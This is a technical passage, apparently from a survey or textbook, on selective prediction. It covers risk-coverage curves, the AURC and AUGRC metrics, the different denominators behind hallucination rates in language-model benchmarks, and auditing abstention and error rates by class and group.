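A system can use a broader group's threshold when a narrow group has too few examples, instead of merging groups in advance. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) does this for multiple-choice questions arranged in a tree. The top group contains every question, and lower groups divide them by properties such as subject and estimated difficulty.

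Each group gets a threshold from an exact binomial bound, with $\delta$ divided by the number of groups. The system tries the narrowest group first. If that group has no certified threshold, or if the question does not meet it, the system tries the next broader group. It abstains if the question meets no group's certified threshold.

The narrow groups tend to answer the easier questions, so the questions left for a broader group are harder than average. Salem and colleagues therefore calibrate each broader group only on questions that the narrower groups did not answer. Their proof requires separate calibration data for each level of the tree, but in most experiments they reused the same data to keep more examples at each level. Reusing the data adds an error term that averaged less than one percentage point but could reach 34 points on a small question set.

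On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, a single threshold exceeded the error limit in up to 47% of trials when the mix of groups changed. With the tree, two of the three language models never exceeded the limit in 500 resampled trials, but the share of questions they answered fell by 22 to 37 percentage points. On the harder MMLU-Pro questions, one of these two models abstained on every question, and the other still slightly exceeded the limit in its worst group.

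The fallback also weakens the guarantee for a group. Suppose a narrow group's own threshold accepts 100 questions with 5 errors. The broader group's threshold then accepts another 100 of the narrow group's questions, with 50 errors, and 900 questions from other groups, also with 50 errors. The broader threshold meets a 10% limit, with 100 errors in 1,000 answers, but the narrow group has 55 errors in 200 answers, or 27.5%. If the limit must hold for every named group, the system should abstain on any question that fails its own group's certified threshold and on every question from a group without one.

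## Reporting and comparing results

A certificate applies to one threshold. A designer needs the error at every coverage level to compare two confidence scores or to see how much a stricter error limit would reduce coverage. The standard plot is the risk-coverage curve, with coverage on the horizontal axis and selective risk on the vertical axis.

### Drawing the risk-coverage curve

The curve needs a labelled test set of $N$ inputs, with the system's answer and confidence score for each.

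1. Sort the inputs from the highest score to the lowest.
2. For each $k$ from 1 to $N$, count the errors $e_k$ among the first $k$ inputs.
3. Plot $e_k/k$ against $k/N$.

The right-hand end of the curve is the ordinary error rate. A useless score gives a roughly flat line at that height. A perfect score keeps the curve at zero until all the correct answers have been accepted, and then the curve rises.

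The left-hand end of the risk-coverage curve is mostly noise because it is based on few answers. The first point covers a single answer, so its error rate is always 0% or 100%. At 20 answers, one error still moves the curve by five percentage points. According to *Conservative Decisions with Risk Scores* (2025), the curve may also be incomplete as coverage approaches zero.

The curve requires a rule for handling tied scores. Without one, if 40 inputs all score exactly 1, the curve depends on their order in the file. *ShiftGuard* (2026) uses the average over random orders within each tie.

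In cross-validation, a different model scores each part of the data, and a score of 0.9 from one model may not mean the same as 0.9 from another. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) therefore computes results separately for each part, and notes that pooling all the scores into one curve can give a noticeably different area under it.

### Two areas and one misplaced error

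Researchers often reduce the curve to the area under it, called AURC. On a test set this is the average of selective risk over all $N$ coverages:

$$\text{AURC}=\frac1N\sum_{k=1}^N\frac{e_k}{k}.$$

Jeremias Traub and colleagues, in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, propose averaging joint error instead. They call the result AUGRC, the area under the generalized risk-coverage curve:

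$$\text{AUGRC}=\frac1N\sum_{k=1}^N\frac{e_k}{N}.$$

Suppose a system answers ten test inputs and gets one wrong. The wrong answer has the highest confidence in one ranking and the second highest in the other.

| Inputs accepted | Selective risk, error in first place | Selective risk, error in second place | Joint error, error in first place | Joint error, error in second place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
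| 1 | 100% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| 2 | 50% | 50% | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 33% | 33% | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 20% | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Average over all ten coverages | 0.293 | 0.193 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

The two rankings differ only when the system accepts a single input. This difference lowers AURC by a third and AUGRC by a tenth.

An error in place $k$ of the ranking adds $\frac1N\left(\frac1k+\frac1{k+1}+\dots+\frac1N\right)$ to AURC and $(N-k+1)/N^2$ to AUGRC. With 10,000 test inputs, an error in first place adds as much to AURC as 14 errors in the middle of the ranking, and as much to AUGRC as two.

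Small differences in the definition also matter when the test set is small. *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (2026) draws straight lines between the points of the joint-error curve, starting from zero, and computes the exact area under them. This changes the two AUGRC values in the example to 0.095 and 0.085. The two conventions differ by the overall error rate divided by $2N$, which can reverse a close comparison between models with different error rates.

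### The case for averaging joint error

Traub and colleagues set out five requirements for a measure that compares systems across all thresholds:

1. It reflects both the accuracy of the classifier and the quality of the ranking.
2. It improves whenever one of these improves and the other stays the same.
3. It judges a ranking by how many swaps separate it from a perfect one.
4. It works with any confidence score, including one that does not come from the classifier's own output.
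5. It works with measures of error other than right or wrong.

They find that AUGRC meets all five and that AURC fails the second and third. For example, suppose ten inputs include two errors, in places 1 and 8 in one ranking and in places 3 and 4 in another. The first ranking puts a wrong answer above a right one in 10 pairs, and the second does so in 12. Lower scores are better on both metrics. The first ranking has the better AUGRC (0.13 against 0.15), but the second has the better AURC (0.252 against 0.327).

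The link between AUGRC and swaps is exact. Let $a$ be the accuracy when the system answers everything, and let $\text{AUROC}_f$ be the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Then

$$\text{AUGRC}=(1-\text{AUROC}_f)\,a(1-a)+\tfrac12(1-a)^2.$$

With a perfect ranking, only the second term remains. With random scores, AUGRC is half the error rate. The formula also has a simple reading. If someone picks two inputs at random, one after the other, AUGRC is the probability that the system gets the first one wrong and is more confident about it than about the second. (The paper describes this probability without regard to the order of the two inputs, which makes it twice as large.)

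To test whether the choice of area matters in practice, Traub and colleagues ranked 13 confidence scores on six image datasets by each area. The top three scores differed between the areas on five of the six datasets. The researchers averaged the ranks over 500 resamplings of each test set and found that most of the differences between scores were statistically significant. However, resampling more often can make even a tiny difference significant, so these tests are weaker evidence than they seem. The researchers also tuned some settings separately for each area, which could account for some of the changes in rank.

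On CIFAR-10, the Deep Gamblers network had higher accuracy and a better ranking by $\text{AUROC}_f$ than a network scored by Monte Carlo dropout, but its AURC was worse. Four of the Deep Gamblers network's 446 errors were mostly responsible for its worse AURC, because they fell within the 27% of images it was most confident about. Both methods made their most confident errors on images that were ambiguous or mislabelled. AURC may therefore penalise a network for labelling mistakes in the data.

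### The case for AURC

The third requirement counts every swap equally, which not every user would accept. In the example with two errors, the ranking with the lower AURC makes no errors until the system accepts a third input, so it is the better choice for someone who will accept only the safest fifth of inputs. At 40% to 70% coverage, it makes twice as many errors as the other ranking, so someone who plans to work in that range should choose the other one.

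Franc and colleagues interpret AURC as the expected selective risk when the required coverage is drawn uniformly at random. AURC therefore suits a score whose users will read only accepted answers and will choose different coverages. AUGRC is less informative about performance at low coverage, because joint error can never exceed coverage. Inspecting a confident error is the only way to tell whether it is a labelling mistake or a dangerous failure.

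AURC is also harder to estimate. Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*, derive its value for a whole population. An error at coverage $\phi$ gets a weight of $-\ln\phi$, which grows without limit towards the most confident predictions. In a sample, the largest possible weight is about 5.2 with 100 inputs and 9.8 with 10,000, so a small test set understates the effect of the most confident errors. They prove that the usual estimate is biased in general but approaches the true value at a rate of $\sqrt{\ln N/N}$, slightly slower than an ordinary average.

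They also tested SELE, a score that Franc and colleagues had proposed as a close approximation to AURC that is easier to use in training. SELE greatly underestimated AURC, and twice SELE usually overestimated it. This is because, for right-or-wrong answers, SELE adds $(N-k+1)/N^2$ for an error in place $k$, so it is an earlier name for the joint-error average. SELE still worked as a training loss. For a small network on CIFAR-10, further training with the ordinary loss gave an AURC of 0.0497, while adding either SELE or a direct estimate of AURC gave 0.0447.

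Neither area measures how a system performs at the setting where it will be used. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) describes a rule that has the better area because it does better at 50–70% coverage, but has the worse error at the planned coverage of 80%. If the coverage is known, the figure to compare is selective risk at that coverage. If the risk limit is known, it is the coverage reached under that limit. Jürgens and colleagues report this coverage for a range of limits and check that the measured risk stays within each one. For applications that need only part of the coverage range, Traub and colleagues suggest taking the area over that part.

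Raw areas are also of little use for comparing results across datasets, because a harder dataset raises them however well the score ranks inputs. *To Predict or Not to Predict?* (2026) rescales the area so that random ranking and ideal ranking mark the ends of the scale. The rescaled area still gives confident errors the same large weight relative to other errors. *UtilityBench* (2026) also proves that no measure based only on the positions of errors in the ranking can distinguish serious errors from minor ones. For example, two screening systems can have identical curves even if one misses cancers at the positions where the other raises false alarms.

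### Three hallucination rates

Tests of language models raise the problem of denominators again. Suppose a model faces 100 factual questions, answers 50 correctly and 20 wrongly, and says "I don't know" to 30. People may call any of these three figures its error or hallucination rate:

- 20 wrong answers out of 100 questions, or 20%. This is joint error.
- 20 out of the 70 questions it attempted, or 29%. This is selective risk.
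- 20 out of the 50 questions it did not answer correctly, or 40%. This has no counterpart among the rates defined earlier. It measures how often the model guesses wrongly when it has no right answer to give.

OpenAI's SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions published in 2024, uses the second denominator. Its "correct given attempted" would be 50 out of 70, or 71%. The third is used in *AA-Omniscience*, a benchmark from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) asked models 6,000 questions on 42 topics and told them to answer only if confident. They define the hallucination rate as wrong answers divided by all responses that were not fully correct, including partly correct answers and abstentions. The Decoder misdescribed it as the share of false responses among "all incorrect attempts", which would be close to 100% for any model.

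A reader can usually work out the other figures from the share of right answers and one other figure. The table lists the figures worked out this way for several published results. Only rows from the same question set are comparable. The third column leaves out partly correct answers.

| Model and question set | Right | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of right and wrong answers | Wrong, of questions not answered correctly |
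|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, AA-Omniscience v1.1 | 79% | 12% | 13% | 57% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, 100Q-Hard | 60% | 27% | 31% | 68% |
| GPT-5 (high), original AA-Omniscience | 39% | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku, original AA-Omniscience | 16% | 22% | 58% | 26% |

The last two rows show how much the rates can differ. By the benchmark's hallucination rate, Haiku looks much more reliable than GPT-5, and Jackson and colleagues class it among the models with lower knowledge and higher reliability. But when either model gave a definite answer, it was wrong more than half the time. Haiku abstained much more often, which helps someone who can look up the missing answers but not someone who relies on the answers it gives.

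The newest figures come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which dropped questions that had become too easy. Fable 5.2 had both the most right answers and the highest net score, which is right answers minus wrong ones as a percentage of all questions. Its net score of 67 implies that it got about 12% of the questions wrong. Its hallucination rate was about 57% because that rate counts only the 21% of questions it didn't answer correctly. Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rates, both 4%, followed by the very small LFM3-1.7B at 8%. If a model knows a fifth of the answers, it can reach 8% only by declining or partly answering about 74% of the questions.

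The row for Mythos Preview comes from *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's April 2026 report on that model. Anthropic graded each answer as correct, incorrect or uncertain, and used the net score as its main figure. All three shares of the total are available, so the denominator is clear.

Other reports are less clear. The Next Web (2026) wrote that the hallucination rate of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra "fell from 12.2% to 4.2%". If the rate is a share of all questions, the earlier model could have matched the new rate by withholding a random two-thirds of its answers. Random withholding would not have lowered the rate if it is a share of attempted questions. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI does not always properly explain in GPT-6 Astra's system card how it ran its evaluations.

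### Scores that move when a model abstains more

In their October 2026 paper, Zhang and colleagues point out that any single score over all questions must assign a value to abstaining. An abstention counts as a wrong answer in accuracy, as a right answer in what they call the hallucination rate (the share of all questions answered wrongly), and as halfway between the two in the net score. A score can therefore change because the model abstains more, even if it has become no better at choosing when to abstain.

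In the example with 100 questions, suppose the model withholds a random half of its 70 answers. It then abstains on 65 questions, and on average 25 right and 10 wrong answers remain.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, of all questions | 20% | 10% |
| Wrong, of attempts | 29% | 29% |
| Wrong, of questions not answered correctly | 40% | 13% |
| Net score | 30 | 15 |

Random abstention lowers the net score here because the model was right more often than wrong, but it raises the score of a model that is wrong more often than right. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a model declining every question would have come fourth, since only three of the 36 models they first tested scored above zero. They considered this a minor problem in practice because even the most cautious model attempted 42% of the questions.

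The net score also builds in a particular tolerance for error. It uses the same values for answers and abstentions as TruthRL's rewards, so it favours any answer that is more likely right than wrong. If the penalty for a wrong answer were nine times as large, the model should answer only when it is at least 90% sure. The net score is of little use to a hospital that can tolerate at most 5% error, because it favours answering even when the answer has a 49% chance of being wrong.

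Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that, on factual questions, the model abstained less often than Mythos 5, gave more right and more wrong answers, and had a slightly lower net score, though the difference was within the error bars. Taken at face value, the lower net score means that wrong answers increased by more than right ones. If Mythos 5 was right more often than wrong, selective risk must have gone up.

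Even selective risk can mislead when coverage differs. Zhang and colleagues compare a model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of them right with one that answers 80% and gets 90% of them right. The first model has the lower error rate by either of the first two denominators, but the second might also get 99% right on the 5% of questions where it is most confident. They therefore raise one model's threshold until its coverage matches the other's, then compare selective risk.

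A model that only answers or declines has no threshold to adjust, so it gives only one pair of coverage and selective risk values. Two such models can still be compared if one has both higher coverage and lower selective risk, because it could withhold answers at random until its coverage matched the other's, and its selective risk would still be lower. If one has higher coverage and the other has lower selective risk, at least one of them needs a confidence score before we can tell which abstains better.

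### A reporting checklist

The table applies the checklist to the screening system that processed 1,000 inputs. The threshold is invented for illustration.

| Item | What to report | Screening system |
|---|---|---|
| Rate and denominator | The name of the rate and both counts | Selective risk: 18 wrong out of 850 accepted, 2.1% |
| Coverage | The share of all inputs accepted, with counts | 850 out of 1,000, 85% |
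| Operating point | The threshold, the data that set it and the limit it was meant to meet | Accept scores of at least 0.90, set on separate calibration data for a joint error of at most 2% |
| Interval | The range, its confidence level and the method | 1.3% to 3.3%, exact binomial, 95% |
| Counts per class | Right, wrong and abstained for each true class | Negatives 792, 8, 100; positives 40, 10, 50 |
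| Empty acceptance | What the report does when a denominator is zero | "Undefined", with the number of cases; none here |

The class counts are the most useful line because, with two classes, a reader can compute all five rates from them. With more classes, computing the error per predicted class also requires the full table of true classes against answers. The counts also show which rates are based on few examples. With 10 errors among 50 accepted positives, for instance, the 95% interval for the error rate runs from 10% to 34%. Results for subgroups, such as age bands or hospitals, should include the same counts.

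The exact interval assumes independent test inputs and a threshold fixed before anyone looked at the test labels. An area such as AURC has no simple binomial interval, so researchers usually resample the test data. *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026) does this for both areas and for the difference between two uncertainty measures on the same images. Comparisons of two systems on the same test set should use the interval for the difference, because separate intervals can overlap even when one system is clearly better. If some patients contribute several images, the resampling should draw patients rather than individual images.

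A report that gives an area should also state which area it is, how it handles ties and whether it pools scores from different models. Many reports leave out what happened to the rejected cases, but the thyroid study states that they went to a separate pathway for review by a radiologist and that the researchers did not count them as correctly classified.

For a language model, the operating point includes the instruction about when to abstain and the amount of reasoning allowed. According to Fortune, OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra included the note "Evaluation scores are the maximum at any effort". If a report gave the highest accuracy and the lowest hallucination rate at any effort, the two figures could come from different settings, and no user could get both at once. All the figures for a selective system should come from the same run.

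If a report averages an error rate over several runs, it should leave out any run with a denominator of zero instead of counting it as 0%, and state how many it left out.

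## Checking errors and abstentions by class and group

Raising the threshold usually lowers selective risk, but the share of wrong answers within a particular class or group can stay the same or rise. Erik Jones, Shiori Sagawa and colleagues showed this in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2021), which they summarize on the Stanford AI Lab blog.

The main example is pleural effusion, excess fluid around the lungs. Doctors often treat it with a chest drain, so drains appear in many X-rays with an effusion and in few without one. A network can learn to detect the drain instead of the fluid. It then does badly on patients who have fluid but no drain because they are still waiting for treatment.

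### Five datasets with a misleading clue

Jones and colleagues used five datasets in which some feature tends to accompany one label but isn't part of what the label means. They grouped the examples by label and feature, with groups such as "effusion, no drain". A network that relies on the feature is accurate in the groups where the feature points to the right label and inaccurate in the others.

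| Dataset | Task | Misleading feature | Accuracy in the worst group as coverage fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Hair colour | Gender | Fell |
| Waterbirds | Water bird or land bird | Background | Rose by at most 10 points, and sometimes fell |
| CheXpert-device | Pleural effusion | Chest drain | Rose by at most 10 points, and sometimes fell |
| CivilComments | Toxic comments | Mention of an identity group | Rose by at most 10 points, and sometimes fell |
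| MultiNLI | Whether one sentence follows from another | Negation words | Rose slowly, staying below 80% until coverage was very low |

(The 10-point limit leaves out very low coverages, where the results are mostly noise.)

Average accuracy rose reliably on all five datasets. The worst group did not improve fastest, even though it had the most wrong answers to withhold, because both softmax response and Monte Carlo dropout were too confident about wrong answers in that group. The chest X-ray result probably overstates the problem for an ordinary hospital, because Jones and colleagues selected images to strengthen the link between drains and effusions.

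### Why a stricter threshold can hurt a group

The explanation uses the margin, which is the model's confidence in its answer, made negative if the answer is wrong. With a threshold $\tau$, the model abstains when the margin is between $-\tau$ and $\tau$. If most of a group's margins are negative, abstaining can remove a larger share of the group's right answers than of its wrong ones.

Suppose margins follow a bell curve with standard deviation 1 in each of two groups. Group A makes up 90% of inputs and has an average margin of 1. Group B makes up the rest and has an average margin of −0.25.

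| Threshold | Coverage | Selective risk, all inputs | Selective risk, group A | Selective risk, group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 20.3% | 15.9% | 59.9% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 13.5% | 8.8% | 63.9% |
| 1 | 50% | 8.6% | 4.4% | 68.2% |
| 1.5 | 30% | 5.4% | 2.0% | 72.5% |

The overall figures hide the problem in group B by making abstention look effective. Keeping abstentions in the denominator also hides it, because the share of all group B inputs answered wrongly falls from 60% to 11%.

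Jones and colleagues prove that, when a group's margins follow a bell curve or one of many other distributions, the group's accuracy rises with the threshold if its accuracy at full coverage is at least 50%, and falls otherwise. A group that starts just above 50% improves but can still fall further behind. If group B's average margin were +0.25, its selective risk would drop from 40.1% to 27.5% over the same thresholds, while group A's would drop to an eighth of its starting value.

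Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026), in *The Margin Knows the Background*, report results that fit this pattern. They tested models that classify a picture by comparing it with text descriptions, using the winning class's lead over the runner-up as the confidence score. On Waterbirds, when the descriptions named only "waterbird" and "landbird", lowering the coverage target from 90% to 70% raised the selective risk of OpenAI's CLIP model in its worst group from 57.2% to 60.8%, although overall selective risk fell from 27.9% to 24.6%. The model was more accurate when the descriptions named 200 species, and the same change in target then lowered the worst group's selective risk from 30.6% to 24.0%.

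The 50% boundary does not hold for every score. With the two-word descriptions and the winning class's raw output as the score, the worst group's selective risk fell from 52.5% to 50.4%.

Abstention sometimes helps the hardest class most. *Improving police recorded crime data for domestic violence and abuse* describes models that infer the relationship between victim and suspect from police notes. When one of these, the language model DistilBERT, abstained on 40% of records, the error among its answers of "current partner", the hardest class, fell from 27% to 9%, the largest improvement of any class. But these are errors per predicted class, so they do not show how many true current-partner cases the model abstained on or labelled as something else.

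### Training for equal accuracy

Jones and colleagues had the most success with models that were about equally accurate in every group before abstention. They trained these models with group DRO, which minimizes the loss of the group whose loss is currently highest. Abstention then improved accuracy at roughly the same rate in every group. Group DRO requires groups defined in advance and a group label for every training example.

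Equal accuracy does not imply equal coverage. Suppose group A has an average margin of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, while group B has an average margin of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. At full coverage, the system is right 84% of the time on both groups. At a threshold of 1, it answers 52% of group A but only 16% of group B.

Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Fair Selective Classification via Sufficiency*, aim for sufficiency, which means that once the network's learned features are known, group membership adds no information about the true label. A given confidence score can then mean the same chance of being right in every group. If that chance also rises with the score, a stricter threshold removes each group's least reliable answers first, so no group's accuracy on the remaining answers can fall. To approach sufficiency, they add a training penalty for any information about the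 label that group membership still adds to the features. A group with mostly low scores will still get few answers.

In *Selective Regression Under Fairness Criteria*, Shah, Bu and colleagues (2021) found the same problem in systems that predict a number. They require every group's performance to improve as coverage falls, and prove that this happens when the representation satisfies sufficiency or is calibrated for both the mean and the variance of the outcome.

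*Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) argues that confidence thresholds penalize small subgroups. When the prediction for a small subgroup is uncertain, its method chooses one consistent with the broader subgroups that contain it, and abstains only when the evidence rules out every consistent prediction. This gives small subgroups more answers, but those answers depend on the broader subgroups being a good guide to the smaller ones.

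Changing the score can also make coverage more even across groups. Sahoo and colleagues measure the coverage gap, which is overall coverage minus the coverage of the least-answered group. The table shows their results for OpenAI's CLIP at an 80% coverage target. The Waterbirds results use species descriptions. In NICO++, a set of photographs in 60 categories, the groups are six settings in which the objects appear.

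| Data | Score | Coverage gap | Selective risk | Selective risk, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Lead over runner-up | 13.3 points | 9.8% | 28.1% |
| Waterbirds | Winner's raw output | 4.2 points | 12.2% | 26.1% |
| NICO++ | Lead over runner-up | 6.1 points | 6.6% | 11.3% |
| NICO++ | Winner's raw output | 6.4 points | 10.9% | 16.7% |

The raw output narrowed the gap on Waterbirds at some cost in overall error. On NICO++ it was worse on all three measures.

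Adding enough random noise to any score will also narrow the gap, because pure noise does not depend on the group. Sahoo and colleagues therefore mix the leading score with increasing amounts of noise and check whether some mixture does at least as well as the alternative score on both the gap and overall risk. For CLIP on NICO++, one mixture did at least as well as the raw output, so the raw output gave no advantage there. A designer who proposes a fairer score should run this comparison first.

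### When class frequencies change

The next table shows how far the overall rates of the screening system move when only the share of positives changes.

| | 1% positive | 10% positive | 50% positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 88.5% | 85.0% | 69.4% |
| Joint error | 1.0% | 1.8% | 5.4% |
| Selective risk | 1.1% | 2.1% | 7.8% |
| Error among "negative" answers | 0.1% | 1.2% | 10.2% |
| Error among "positive" answers | 69% | 16.7% | 2.2% |
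| Class error, positives | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Accepted class error, positives | 20% | 20% | 20% |

If $\pi$ is the share of positives, selective risk is

$$S(\pi)=\frac{\pi E_1+(1-\pi)E_0}{\pi\phi_1+(1-\pi)\phi_0},$$

where $E_k$ is the class error and $\phi_k$ the share of class $k$ that the system accepts. A designer can use the formula to find where a limit fails. With a 3% limit on selective risk, this system fails once positives exceed about 17% of inputs. At any mix of classes, though, its selective risk stays at or below 20%, its largest accepted class error.

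Guarantees on class error and accepted class error still hold after such a change if the inputs within each class keep the same distribution and the system keeps the same thresholds. A new scanner or a change in how doctors assign the labels can break the first condition.

A change in the mix of cases within a class is harder to notice. Suppose 90% of positives are typical cases with a 5% class error, and 10% are early cases with a 55% class error. The class error for all positives is 10%. If a new screening campaign raises the share of early cases to 30%, the class error for all positives rises to 20%, even though the error rates for typical and early cases haven't changed.

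Some systems break the second condition automatically. If software resets the threshold to keep coverage at 85%, a rise in positives will make it accept inputs it used to abstain on, and the error rate within each class will change.

### Acceptance by true class in mammography

The Dutch mammography study lets us estimate how often the AI model accepts exams with cancer and exams without it. RSNA reports a cancer prevalence of 9.8 per 1,000 among exams where the model was certain and 8.6 per 1,000 among the rest. The model was certain about 38% of exams, so 1,000 exams would divide as follows.

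| | Model decides | Radiologists decide | Share the model decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 3.7 | 5.3 | 41% |
| No cancer | 377 | 614 | 38% |

The model therefore did not abstain disproportionately on the rare class. The two prevalence figures have wide, overlapping intervals, so the small difference in acceptance could easily be due to chance.

When the model was certain, its sensitivity (the share of cancers it detected) was 85.4%, compared with 88.9% for double reading. If the 85.4% applies at the thresholds the researchers chose, cancers have an accepted class error of 14.6% and a class error of about 6%. The half of the data used for evaluation would contain about 77 accepted cancers, so the 3.5-point difference from double reading is about three women.

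The model was uncertain more often about younger women with dense breasts, so they would get less of any benefit from automation. An audit would need error rates by age and breast density, which RSNA does not give.

### Auditing the system

Suppose the 1,000 screening inputs divide by age as follows.

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Share accepted | Error among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
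| Positive, 50 and over | 36 | 4 | 30 | 57% | 10% |
| Positive, under 50 | 4 | 6 | 20 | 33% | 60% |
| Negative, 50 and over | 465 | 3 | 32 | 94% | 0.6% |
| Negative, under 50 | 327 | 5 | 68 | 83% | 1.5% |

The selective risk for people under 50 is 3.2%, but the system answers only a third of the positives in that group, and most of those answers are wrong.

An audit can proceed in six steps.

1. Count right answers, wrong answers and abstentions for each combination of class and group, at the threshold in use. A measure of ranking quality over all thresholds is not a substitute. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) tested 117 chest X-ray models and found a significant race difference in the false positive rate in all of them, but a significant difference in AUROC, a measure of ranking, in only 40. In the median model, the most affected race group had 21 more false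 positives per 100 X-rays without the finding than the least affected group.

2. Compute all five error rates for each group. Here, 20% of all positives under 50 are answered wrongly, compared with 5.7% of older ones. Among "positive" answers, 5 of 9 are wrong for people under 50 and 3 of 39 for older people.

3. Compare coverage between classes and between groups. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) did this for software that predicts pupils' answers, set to abstain on about 20% of cases. Abstention ranged from 19% to 22% by gender, but it was 15–18% in school years 5 to 8 and 22–29% in years 9 to 11. The study does not call this unfair, because it found no group deferred more than its difficulty warranted. Checking such a claim requires the errors as well as the abstentions.

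4. Put an interval on every rate. For the 6 errors among 10 accepted young positives, the 95% Wilson interval, which works reasonably well for small samples, runs from 31% to 83%. For the 4 errors among 40 older ones, it runs from 4% to 23%.

5. Recompute the overall rates for every mix of classes that the system might plausibly meet, using the formula above.

6. Repeat the audit on recent data.

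In step 3, the auditor can also calculate what a group's error would be if abstention ignored group. Sahoo and colleagues use this reference, following Jones and colleagues. It withholds the same overall numbers of right and wrong answers as the real system, but picks at random which right answers and which wrong answers to withhold. In the bell-curve example at 50% coverage, group B's selective risk would be 35.5% under this reference, but it is actually 68.2%. The calculation needs the labels that the system computed but withheld, so the software should save them.

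Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, warns that common measures often flag differences in small groups that are only noise, while fixed cut-offs miss real differences in large ones. He proposes using Wald tests, which rely on large samples, for big groups and Bayesian inference for small ones, and calculating the smallest difference that each group's data could reveal. In a small group, ten accepted positives with no errors would still be compatible with a true error rate of 26%.

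Sahoo and colleagues leave out the worst group's risk when any group has fewer than 25 accepted images. Applying that rule to each row of the age table would remove the worst result. It is better to print the counts and a wide interval, and to warn that an auditor who examines 20 cells should expect about one to look unusual by chance.

Recent data are often incomplete, which makes the system look more accurate than it is. Experts read the cases on which it abstains, but perhaps no one checks the patients it declares healthy. Someone therefore has to send a random sample of accepted cases to experts, or follow patients long enough for missed disease to appear.

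Unlabelled data can still provide an early warning. In the screening example, if positives rose to 30% of inputs and nothing else changed, the share of inputs answered "positive" would rise from 4.8% to 12.6%, and coverage would drop from 85% to 77%. If "positive" answers rise to 12.6% but coverage stays at 85%, the inputs within at least one class must have changed, because a change in class frequencies alone would have lowered coverage.

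### Signs of trouble

The clearest warning sign is a class or group that the system nearly always refuses. Its accepted class error means little because it is based on a handful of cases at most. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) argues that deferring uncertain cases to humans is not a neutral fix, because uncertainty is concentrated in under-represented groups. Rabanser and Papernot also warn of strategic abstention, in which an institution uses uncertainty as an excuse to defer people it would rather not serve. An auditor can look for this by checking whether the refused group's withheld predictions were less accurate.

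A system may also hardly ever recognize one of its classes. *Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction in Brain-Tumour MRI Classification* (Alshamlan, 2026) evaluates a network that grades brain tumours from MRI slices and answers every input. The network was 74% accurate but recognized only 9% of low-grade slices (interval 6% to 14%). Always answering "high-grade" would have been right 79% of the time. A different classifier in the same study benefited from abstention. It withheld 18 of 1,000 answers, 12 of them wrong, which lowered selective risk from 3.4% to 2.2%. Alshamlan concludes that one module's reliability cannot be assumed for another.

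If a group's error rises as the threshold gets stricter, a separate threshold for that group will not help. The system should abstain on the whole group until the designer has a better score or classifier for it.

The ceiling on accuracy among accepted inputs (accuracy at full coverage divided by coverage) also applies within each group, so sometimes no confidence score can make a group's accepted answers accurate enough. *One Score, Two Decisions* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) checks this ceiling for rare-disease diagnosis. Eight small language models ranked the right diagnosis first in about 40% of the less rare cases, but in at most 4.6% of the ultra-rare ones. Even with a perfect confidence score, a model that answered only a tenth of the ultra-rare cases would be right on at most 46% of those it answered. Exomiser, a specialized tool that compares a patient's symptoms with known disease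 profiles, was right on 13.3% of the ultra-rare cases, and on 29.0% of the tenth where its top diagnosis had the largest lead over the runner-up.
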